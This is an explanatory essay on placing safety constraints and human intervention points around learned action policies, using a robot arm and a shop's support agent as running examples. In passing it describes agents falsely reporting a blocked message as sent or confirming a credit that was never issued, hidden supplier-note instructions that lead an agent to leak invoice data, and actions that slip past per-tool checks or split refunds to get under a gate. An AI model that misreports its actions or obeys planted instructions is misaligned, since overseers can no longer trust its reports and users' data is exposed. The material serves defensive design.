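# Where to place human oversight and external safety constraints around learned action policies

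## Background: what a learned policy is and what surrounds it

A learned action policy is a function, fitted to data, that maps what a system observes to the action it takes next. Robots, driverless cars and software agents that run on language models all depend on such functions. The system carries out the policy's output, for example by turning a motor or sending a payment. A predictive model instead produces an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, which a person or another process uses to make a decision.

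A policy's mistakes can have real-world effects, so engineers surround it with safeguards. Software checks actions, hardware limits force and speed, and people approve some steps and can halt others. Researchers disagree about how much of this protection a policy should learn in training and how much should sit outside it.

Most of the vocabulary comes from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The *state* is the full condition of the system and its surroundings. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines it as a collection of variables sufficient to predict how the whole will behave. An *observation* is the information the policy receives, which is often noisy and incomplete. In a maze, for example, the view ahead may show a door that could be in many different places (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement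 Learning*). An *action* is the policy's output at one step. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions over a run.

Murphy writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. Without the rewards, it reads

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where each s is a state, each a is an action, and π is the policy, expressed as the probability of each action in a given state. Training changes the π factors. The others belong to the world: how a mug slides, how an angry customer answers. This form assumes that the policy receives the full state. Where it does not, the policy may need the history of its observations as well.

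### Once round the loop

A robot arm that moves mugs from a tray into a carton might receive 20 motion commands a second, one every 50 milliseconds. This is an ordinary rate. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs a simulated arm at it, and *SAIL* (2025) uses it as the default for a real arm, to match the rate of the human demonstrations. In *VLSA*, each command specifies the velocity of the arm's hand, its rotation speed, and an instruction to the gripper.

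In each turn of the loop, the policy receives an observation from cameras and joint sensors, together with the task in words ("put the blue mugs in the carton"), and computes a command. The motors execute the command and the hand moves a few millimetres. The cameras then capture a slightly different picture, which the policy uses to compute the next command.

Many policies compute more slowly than the arm moves. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of robot policies that take in images and language, report that large ones run at a few hertz (times a second) and usually output a *chunk*, a batch of future actions, from a single observation. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of 16 lasts the arm 0.8 seconds, so its last command is based on an image at least three quarters of a second old. If someone reaches into the carton in the meantime, that command won't reflect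 it. *vla.simd* (2026) warns for this reason against treating the rate at which a policy supplies actions as the rate at which it receives feedback.

The other example is a customer-service agent for an online shop. It is a language model with tools that let it read customer records, draft replies, issue refunds and delete accounts. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the database returns the record. That record is the model's next observation, and its next action might be to issue a refund or ask for the delivery address.

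*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents of this kind and identifies their states, actions and observations. The database contents are a hidden state that the agent can reach only through tool calls. Tool calls and messages are the actions, and tool outputs and the customer's answers are the observations. A database call has a fixed result, but the simulated customer's reply varies from run to run. In the retail version, 7 of the 15 tools write to the database. The actions of the shop's agent can be divided the same way. Looking up a record or writing a draft without sending it leaves the shop unchanged, while a refund moves money. Deleting an account may be an *irreversible action*, one whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost.

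(Yao and colleagues use "policy" for the shop's written rules, as companies do. Here it always means the learned function.)

Both examples are *closed loops*, meaning that the system's actions change what it observes next. An experiment in *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much a policy can depend on this feedback. A learned policy steered a droplet along an L-shaped path with 404 motor commands in 20.2 seconds, or 20 per second, the same rate as the arm. The researchers then replayed the same commands without the camera. The droplet stayed close to its earlier course on the first straight stretch, but at the corner it went off course and stopped. Since the commands were identical, the droplet must have rounded the corner the first time because the policy adjusted each command to the effect of the last one. Engineers call control without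 this feedback *open-loop*, and *Physical AI* (2026) treats the difference between open and closed loops as a spectrum. An arm that executes a chunk of 16 commands is somewhere in the middle, because it acts without feedback for 0.8 seconds before it is corrected.

### How a policy gets its behaviour

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a recorder stores each observation with the accompanying action. Training then adjusts the policy until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. The amount of data varies widely. Kadam and Parsa cite one method, ACT, that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, and a general-purpose model, π₀, that was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. A policy trained this way can still drift, because small departures from the demonstrations compound once it runs on its own.

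Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of demonstrations. The function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total. The learner has to try actions whose consequences are not yet known, so unsafe actions can occur during training as well as after it. The two approaches work well together. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. On the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

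Most developers now start with a large model that has already learned from text and images on the web, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of task data. For robots, the result is a *vision-language-action model*. RT-2, the first model called this, expressed robot actions as text tokens so that a model built to produce words could produce movements. Improved fine-tuning raised the average score of another such model, OpenVLA, from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. But Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so the OpenVLA score calls for some caution.

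Customer-service agents are trained in much the same way. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) used some of a company's logged support conversations for supervised fine-tuning, the text equivalent of imitation, and some for reinforcement learning. All these methods produce a very large set of numerical parameters. An inspector cannot find a line among them that says "no refund above £50", or change the limit to £40 by editing one.

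### What stands between the policy and the world

The *constraint layer* is everything outside the learned policy that can block, alter or replace an action. In the notation of Hsu and colleagues, a policy's output π(s) passes through a function φ, and the machine executes φ(s, π(s)). If the proposed action is acceptable, φ should return it unchanged.

For the arm, the layer sits between the policy and the motors. Every 50 milliseconds it receives a command, either directly from the policy or from the current chunk. It checks the command against the latest sensor readings, corrects it if necessary, and sends it to the controller that drives the joints. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) describes a very simple version. The policy runs at about 10 hertz, the controller below it runs at about 1,000 hertz, and the software limits any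 commanded rotation to 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees. A *safety filter*, a more elaborate layer for physical machines, changes each command only as much as safety requires.

For the shop's agent, a *gate*, a check that decides whether a tool call may go ahead, fits between the model's request and the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request, while other code performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. If the gate refuses a call, the policy receives the refusal as an observation and may respond to it badly. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a gateway refuses a support bot's message, and checks whether the bot wrongly reports that the message was sent.

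The layer can also act earlier, by limiting the actions the policy can choose from. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a shield that overwrites an unsafe choice from one that gives the policy a list of safe actions. Taking the account-deletion tool away from the shop's agent is a crude form of the second kind.

An *intervention point* is a place in the process where a person can approve, change or stop what the policy does. The shop has one just before a refund executes, when the request waits for a supervisor to approve or reject it. Another is between drafting a reply and sending it. Nobody can review each of the arm's commands, because 50 milliseconds is too short to judge a motion. An operator can instead intervene by approving the job before it starts, taking over the controls, or pressing the stop button.

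At some points, a person can intervene only if the policy gives them the chance. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) reproduces retail rules from a successor to τ-bench, written as instructions in a 1,158-word document. The agent is told to get an explicit yes from the customer before an exchange, and to transfer the customer to a human on request. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own test, τ-bench, an agent might issue a return without asking for confirmation and still receive full marks, because the scoring compares the final database and the required information in the replies.

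### Constraints learned and constraints imposed

That example depends on the difference between a constraint the policy learns and one that holds whatever the policy outputs. Könighofer and colleagues use this distinction to sort methods of safe reinforcement learning. Designers can lower the reward for unsafe actions or add a separate penalty for them, both of which change what the policy learns. They can also block unsafe actions as the system runs. Penalties in training make unsafe actions less likely but do not guarantee that the trained policy will never choose one. Hu and colleagues call such a penalty a soft objective, as opposed to a hard constraint, and add that retraining takes substantial resources and is difficult to apply to existing models.

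Even when they read like fixed rules, written instructions to a language model count as part of the learned policy, because their effect depends on how the model responds to text. τ-bench contains both written instructions and constraints enforced by tools. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The airline's baggage allowances appear only in the rule document, so the agent can enter the wrong number of bags to charge for.

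The imposed constraint is still not better in every respect. Its guarantee holds relative to a model of the world, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, and the shield does not stop a danger that the model omits. Hu and colleagues prove that their arm's hand will not hit an obstacle, assuming the perception software has identified and enclosed the obstacle correctly. Harm can also come from something other than the actions the layer was built to check. In another task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although no tool can issue one. The wrong reply confirms the credit anyway. A gate on refunds would not catch this, because the agent never makes a refund call. Only a well-trained policy or a check on the replies themselves would prevent the false confirmation.

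### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A *miss* is a harmful action that a check or reviewer lets through, and a *false block* is a harmless action that a check or reviewer refuses. As a hypothetical example, suppose the shop's agent requests 1,000 refunds in a month, 20 of them are harmful (such as fraudulent claims or refunds to the wrong customer's account), and a gate examines them all.

| | Gate refuses | Gate lets through |
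|---|---|---|
| **Harmful refund (20)** | 15 correct refusals | 5 misses |
| **Harmless refund (980)** | 49 false blocks | 931 correct approvals |

The gate misses 5 of 20 harmful refunds (25%) and blocks 49 of 980 harmless ones (5%). A supervisor who reviews its 64 refusals will therefore find that 49 of them, about three in four, are mistakes, even though the gate catches most of the harmful refunds. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because this gate decides 946 of 1,000 cases correctly, while a gate that approved everything would decide 980 correctly and stop no harmful refunds.

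It is just as easy to build a check that blocks everything. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can avoid collisions by never moving, but that some customers might return such a robot. Most checks have a threshold between allowing everything and blocking everything, and a stricter setting generally misses fewer harmful actions but blocks more acceptable ones. How many errors of each kind a system can tolerate depends on the harm they do. Wrongly deleting an account, for example, does more harm than wrongly refunding a mug.

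The acceptable rate of false blocks also depends on how often the policy acts. The 5% rate holds up 49 refunds a month, but it would interrupt a harmless movement about once a second on a robot arm that receives 72,000 commands an hour. To keep false blocks down to one an hour, the arm's constraint layer would need a rate of roughly 1 in 72,000.

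## How acting differs from predicting

The same neural network can be a predictive model in one product and a policy in another. Suppose a network reads a customer's complaint and outputs "refund £18". It is a predictor if a clerk decides what to do with the figure, and a policy if the shop's software sends the money. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this the move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention. The move changes four things that affect where a safeguard can go.

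### What changes when software carries out the output

A predictor affects the world through a separate process that decides how to use its output. A loan officer who sees a default probability of 140% will ignore it, and may have information about the applicant that the model lacks. Zhu and Cai describe a range of authority that runs from recommendations, through reversible actions that a person approves, to direct changes. When a system makes changes directly, nobody is there to catch an absurd output, so engineers have to write the loan officer's common-sense checks into the constraint layer or train them into the policy.

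The second change is the closed loop, in which a policy's actions affect its later inputs. A default model's error on one applicant doesn't change the next application, but if the arm nudges a mug two centimetres to the left, the next camera image shows the mug where no demonstrator may ever have left one. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the usual assumption of supervised learning that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

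For a language model, the altered input is the conversation. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that leaving failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors tended to share the structure of the old ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that hiding all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but prompting the model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem. Hiding old turns suits only tasks that don't depend on them, and the shop's agent may need the delivery address the customer gave at the start.

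The third change concerns refusals. When a predictor declines to answer, the case usually goes to a person and is decided a little later. Refusing a policy's action is itself an action, because the world keeps changing in the meantime. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second, so refusing its policy's braking command has the same effect as ordering the car to carry on. A constraint layer therefore needs a *fallback*, the behaviour that takes over when it refuses the policy's action or can find no safe correction. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a robot arm over an empty table but a bad one for an arm that has just pinned somebody's hand. Delay usually matters less in software, where most refunds can wait an hour. But if an agent has already cancelled an order and the constraint layer then refuses the refund, the customer is left without the item or the money, and the refusal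 may also change what the agent proposes next.

Accuracy on recorded data is much weaker evidence about a policy than about a predictor. A bank can score a new default model on last year's loans because the model had no influence on who repaid them. But a recording of someone steering a robot arm contains only the situations that person steered into. A policy might reproduce 99% of the recorded commands, and that score would give no information about what it does two centimetres off the path. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) measures error on held-out demonstrations but uses it only for analysis, not as a proxy for task success.

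### How small errors compound

The gap between recorded accuracy and performance can be quantified. If a predictor handles T separate cases and gets each one wrong with probability ε, its expected errors add up to εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is one expected error.

Now take a policy that imitates a demonstrator and disagrees with the demonstrator in 1% of the situations the demonstrator visits. A hundred commands are five seconds of the arm's work. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in familiar situations, where its error rate is ε. After the mistake it may be somewhere the recordings never went, and its error rate there could be anything. The pessimistic assumption is that it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of 1 per step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out this reasoning in brief: the first error falls on step t with probability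 ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all t gives

expected cost = T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)^T] / ε

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to about 37 wrong steps, against one for the predictor.

Ross and Bagnell proved a more general result, which doesn't assume that errors are spread evenly over the run. If the average error rate on the demonstrator's path is ε, the chance of at least one error in T steps is at most εT. A run with an error scores at most T worse than the demonstrator's run. Multiplying the two shows that, on average, the policy scores at most εT × T = εT² worse than the demonstrator.

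At ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 errors, so it allows the policy to fail at every step. A policy can do this badly if it always gets the first command wrong and never returns to the demonstrator's path, even if it would get the other 99 commands right on that path. Its average error rate on the path is exactly 1%, but it gets all 100 steps wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) confirm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight in this sense, because on some problems the total error does grow with the square of T.

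| Error rate ε | Steps T | Separate predictions (εT) | Policy lost after first error | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the predictor's errors and nearly quadruples the lost policy's.

Feeding a model's outputs back in as inputs can lead to many more mistakes, even if the model doesn't control a moving machine. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item. If the model has to use its own previous output instead, their formula gives up to about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps at the same 1% error rate.

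The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how much a constraint layer could help. If the policy never recovers, an error on step 1 puts the arm off course for 100 steps and an error on step 91 for 10, so catching early departures matters most. Suppose the layer detects every departure and brings the arm back to a familiar position within 5 steps. The policy still makes about one error per run, but the expected number of steps off course falls from 37 to around 5. This requires no improvement in the policy, but it does depend on the layer detecting the departure and on the arm being able to return to a familiar position.

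### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The standard remedy in training is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced. DAgger first trains a policy on demonstrations, then runs it and has the expert label each state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. It adds these pairs to the original data, retrains on the full set, and repeats the cycle. Over several rounds, the data comes to include the awkward situations the policy gets into.

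The resulting bound on extra cost is uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover at a cost of three steps, u is 3, and the bound for our example falls from 100 to 3. If the mug has smashed, no expert can recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. So DAgger helps with recoverable mistakes, but something else must still stop irreversible actions before they happen.

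*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that human experts find it hard to give good corrections under this procedure, because constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate. In a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), the expert watches, takes control when the system enters an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe.

A language agent's expert can be another model, which can label without fatigue. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used DAgger to train small software-repair agents, with a larger model as the teacher. On 466 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the smaller student solved 27.3% with DAgger and 22.9% with plain imitation of the teacher's recordings. The larger student solved 29.8% and 23.4%, respectively. They also measured how far the smaller student's choices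 diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached on its own. Under plain imitation, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. A developer who tested only on the teacher's recordings would not have measured that later rise.

### When the worst case applies

For over a decade, many researchers took the εT² result to mean that learning from recordings alone was fundamentally worse than learning with an expert on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this conclusion was too strong. They counted runs that contain any disagreement with the expert, whereas the older analysis counted wrong steps. When a policy is trained with the *log loss*, which heavily penalises assigning a low probability to the recorded action, the chance of any disagreement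 in a run falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the length of the run. A run that goes wrong can fall short of the expert by at most T, so the total shortfall grows with T rather than T². In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be the same for every length, longer tasks were no harder to imitate.

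This doesn't contradict the table, which takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues' result is about how fast the errors shrink as demonstrations accumulate. It assumes that the policy can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Under these conditions, they prove that no method that can consult the expert does better in every case.

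Robots don't meet those conditions well. A policy can pick the same word as an expert, but it will hardly ever output exactly the same velocity. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems in which the ratio of any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation to its error on the demonstrations grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. In their simulation, sending no commands eventually did better than any learned policy. More complex policies, including those that output chunks of actions, can avoid this growth, and so can policies trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations. For unstable systems, such as a balancing robot, they prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid it in general.

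Real experts also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who sometimes acts at random. If this happens more than about once per run, the number of recordings needed to match the expert's mistake-free behaviour grows exponentially with the length of the run. The growth is only polynomial if the learner can query the same unreliable expert about the states the learner itself reaches. A company's support logs contain clerks' mistakes, so this result seems to fit a company that trains an agent on its logs better than Foster and colleagues' result does.

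How much compounding matters in practice is less settled. Lazzati and colleagues found in simulation that chunking reduces compounding, but that a policy that outputs one action at a time from a deliberately old observation does just as well on the same tasks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot executes before it looks again. Compounding errors strongly influenced the best number only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. With more data, three rounds of a partly automated HG-DAgger shifted the results only modestly. I read the εT² bound as a reason to test policies in operation, not as a forecast of how often a well-trained one will fail.

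### Predictions that change what they predict

One objection to distinguishing policies from predictors is that many predictions also change the world. A traffic forecast, for example, sends drivers down other roads. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this effect by making the data a model receives depend on which model is in use.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's standard interest rate. The bank charges riskier borrowers more, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises actual defaults by half a point. A model trained on old loans predicts 10%, but 15% default. The bank retrains it to predict 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 20%, where they would match the actual default rate, but the predictions would have caused half of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point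 *performatively stable* and prove that repeated retraining converges to one if the world's response to the model is weak enough. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of defaults, the forecasts would keep rising.

So a predictor can have a feedback loop too, and its accuracy on recorded data can be just as misleading. But the bank decides separately how to use the forecast, so it could stop linking the interest rate to it tomorrow without changing the model. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) suggests a remedy within training, which is to hide the system's answer on randomly chosen occasions and score its accuracy only on those, so that training never rewards a forecast for making itself come true.

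Recommendations that people approve unread are a harder case. If a supervisor clicks "approve" on every refund, then in the notation used earlier φ(s, π(s)) = π(s) every time, and the supervisor adds only delay. The shop has a policy, even if its documentation calls it something else. The useful question is whether the supervisor would have stopped a wrong output, and an operator can find out only by measuring. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They also insist on assessing the whole configuration of model, surrounding software, environment and the people who delegate authority. That seems right, and it answers most of the objection, because the line between acting and predicting, though blurred for networks, is much clearer for deployed systems.

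### Keeping the learned part a predictor

One response to the problems that acting causes is to build systems that don't act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His model was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A *tool AI*, as he called it, would calculate which action best serves a goal, then explain the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent would carry out the action. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year that people cannot check a sufficiently complicated plan by reading it, so the goal behind the plan needs as much care as if the machine were carrying it out. This objection is strong for plans nobody can follow, but much weaker for simple actions that a person can check, such as issuing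 a refund.

Robotics has a version of this separation that runs without a person. A learned *world model* predicts what will happen after a given action, and an ordinary search program chooses the action. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) works this way when it controls an arm. The search tries many possible movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The arm makes that movement, and the process repeats with a new observation. This design is attractive for safety because the goal and the limits are in the search, where an engineer can read and edit them, for example by adding a line of code that keeps the hand below the rim of a carton.

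But the model and the search together do everything a policy does, in a closed loop. To plan several steps ahead, the search feeds the model its own predictions, so errors compound within the plan. The search also picks the action with the best predicted result, which favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Searching is slow, too. V-JEPA 2 needed seconds to choose each action, while the arm in our example needs a command every 50 milliseconds.

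The best-known argument against tool AI is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that firms that let their systems act will tend to beat firms that spend time and money having a person read and approve each recommendation. It also argues that acting makes systems more capable, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations learns more from each. The DAgger results are a modest example, since the student improved by acting and being corrected. Branwen's economic prediction has broadly held. Zhu and Cai describe language models that since 2023 have gained control of browsers, desktops, robots and laboratory instruments. The same review finds much stronger evidence that the range of tasks these systems can do has grown than that they finish tasks reliably or recover from failures, so people are delegating to them before delegation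 has been shown to be safe.

One answer, from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), is that competition rewards speed mostly in small, frequent decisions. Large strategic decisions are slow anyway, he argued, so a firm loses little by leaving them to people. In the running examples, nobody can approve the arm's commands one at a time, but a shop can make account deletions wait for a supervisor and stay in business. Gwern's argument is therefore strong for actions like the arm's commands and weak for actions like account deletions, provided the supervisor actually reads the request.

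In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious non-acting design called *Scientist AI*. It would have no goals in the world. It would form theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Because they expect other developers to build agents anyway, they also propose using it as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This puts a learned predictor inside the constraint layer, where its mistakes don't directly move anything but still affect which actions go ahead. Wrongly blocking a braking command is as dangerous here as it would be with any other check. An agent that searches hard for ways to finish its task may also find harmful actions that the guardrail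 wrongly rates as safe, just as the arm's planner finds errors in its world model that make plans look better than they are.

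## Finding the points where an action can be stopped

Even a perfect estimate of harm can't stop a refund that has already gone through, and it won't help if the agent has a second way to send money. Before writing any safety checks, engineers therefore need to know what the policy can do, how each action reaches the outside world, and how long that takes.

### Listing the actions

An action inventory lists everything the policy can do. For each action it gives the worst effect, whether anyone can undo that effect, and the time between the proposal and the effect. For the shop's agent and the robot arm, it might begin like this:

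| Action | Worst effect | Can anyone undo it? | Time before the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | Another customer's address enters the conversation | Only until a reply reveals it | Milliseconds |
| Send a reply | Private data or a false promise reaches a customer | No | Seconds, or longer if the shop queues replies |
| Issue a refund | Money goes to a fraudster | Sometimes | As long as the shop chooses |
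| Delete an account | The customer's history is gone | Only from a backup | As long as the shop chooses |
| Move the arm's hand | The hand strikes a person | No | 50 milliseconds or less |
| Close the gripper | It crushes a finger | No | 50 milliseconds or less |
| Start a packing job | Any of the arm's effects above | No, though an operator can halt the rest of the job | As long as the operator chooses |

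The worst effect of an action depends on what the system will accept, which may be far more than its designers expect the policy to request. A refund tool that takes any amount and any account number belongs in the inventory as "send any sum to anyone". *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. If the shop's software issues refunds from an administrator's login, the worst effect is whatever an administrator can do. Even a mouse click may have a serious effect, such as confirming a deletion.

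Some tools are too general to list this way, because an agent that can run scripts can do anything a script can do. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, run such an agent on an isolated virtual machine and list the channels out of it: files, the network and messages to the user. A script can affect things outside the machine only through these few channels.

The "undo" column also needs care, because withdrawing an agent's permission stops its future reads but doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted or recall information that somebody has received (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). If the payment service doesn't respond, the refund may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The shop should count the money as spent until the service confirms otherwise. The inventory can also go out of date even if a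 tool's name and inputs stay the same. For example, a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside company has a new worst effect.

### Following an action to the world

A safeguard can go in six places along an action's route, from the plan to the repair of damage afterward.

The first place to stop an action is the plan. For the arm, the plan is the job ("put the blue mugs in the carton"), and for a software agent it may be a list of steps. There are often minutes to spare at this point, and it is the best place to compare different ways of doing the task. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to write a report and could either process the approved records locally or fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, so a later check that tests only whether each step needs its permission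 would approve them all. A check on the plan can't control steps the policy takes that the plan doesn't mention.

Next, designers can limit which actions an agent can choose. Removing the account-deletion tool, for example, adds no delay during a run, and no one has to judge whether a given deletion is acceptable. But the designer must decide without knowing the particular case, and another permitted tool may have the same effect. An agent with no refund tool can still give money away if it can issue vouchers.

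The third place to stop an action is after the policy has proposed the exact action but before anything executes it. A check here can compare the arguments of a call, or an arm's velocity command, with the current state of the world. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a valid command to shut down a server without realising that the server is a critical database. The paper's design treats each output as a proposal and tests it against the true state of the system, which the model may not know. The design's guarantee depends on every change passing through the check.

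A single proposal can also contain many operations. If the agent asks to run a script, a check on the request may have only the script's name to examine. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It can refuse one harmful operation inside a tool and let the harmless ones continue.

The fourth place is the device or service that carries out the action, such as the motor controller or the payment company's API (the interface through which other software calls it). It receives the final request but usually little information about the reason for it. Zhou and Zhang describe a failure at this point in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver any message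 to any recipient. Either the credential has to include the user's restriction, or an earlier check has to enforce it. On the arm, the controller can enforce limits on force and rotation about a thousand times a second, but a command to move slowly towards someone's hand is within those limits.

The environment can also impose limits without examining any action. A fence keeps people out of the arm's reach, and a refund account that holds £500 can't pay out more than that. An agent can't use administrator credentials that aren't on its computer, whatever it outputs. These limits work at any speed and don't depend on anyone predicting the policy's mistakes. But they don't block anything within the limit, including £500 of fraudulent refunds.

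Repair is the last resort. By this stage the shop knows what happened, which it couldn't know at any earlier check, but it can only reverse the effect. Repair counts as a safeguard for an action only if its effect is reversible and somebody notices it in time. A backup helps with a deleted account, but not with a private address that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

### The reference monitor

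The classic account of what makes a stopping point trustworthy predates learned policies by decades. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so its designers had to assume that a legitimate user might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

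- The system always invokes it, with no route around it.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A monitor must be invoked for every access and be small enough to verify, and Anderson described a real system that failed these requirements. On a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read from or write to a device, the operating system did this for it, mostly with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

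Anderson's requirements also apply to a learned policy, even if nobody thinks it is hostile, because nobody can predict all its outputs. For the shop's refund gate, they mean that no other tool or script available to the agent can reach the payment service directly, that the agent can't edit the gate's code or its record of past refunds, and that the gate is short enough for an engineer to read in full. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that safety rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of these requirements. In the coding agents they tested, access checks were in individual tools, so an action that one tool refused could still be possible by another route.

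Developers can easily overestimate how many routes they have covered. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths from agent to system in an experimental operating system passed through a check. A rebuilt test counted 59 paths, 43 of which passed through the check. Any list of stopping points therefore needs to come with tests of its coverage.

The size requirement is hard to meet when guardrails are themselves learned. No one can fully analyse a language model that judges whether an action is harmful, and the arm's safety filter may depend on a large vision model to find obstacles. Hempel and colleagues separate the power to hold an action from the judgement about whether to release it. Every outgoing action must pass through a small monitor, which holds it and applies written rules. A language model or a person decides only the cases that those rules leave open.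 A wrong judgement can still release a harmful action, but only in those cases.

### Checking too low

A gate that checks steps individually can approve each step and still allow the harm. If the shop's gate permits refunds of up to £50, a £180 refund can go through as four refunds of £45. The gate needs a running total for each customer. If several agents issue refunds, it also has to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise, two agents may both see that £50 remains and both refund it. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem when an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one.

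A running total is easy to keep, but other combinations of steps are harder to detect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a check on this step alone finds nothing wrong.

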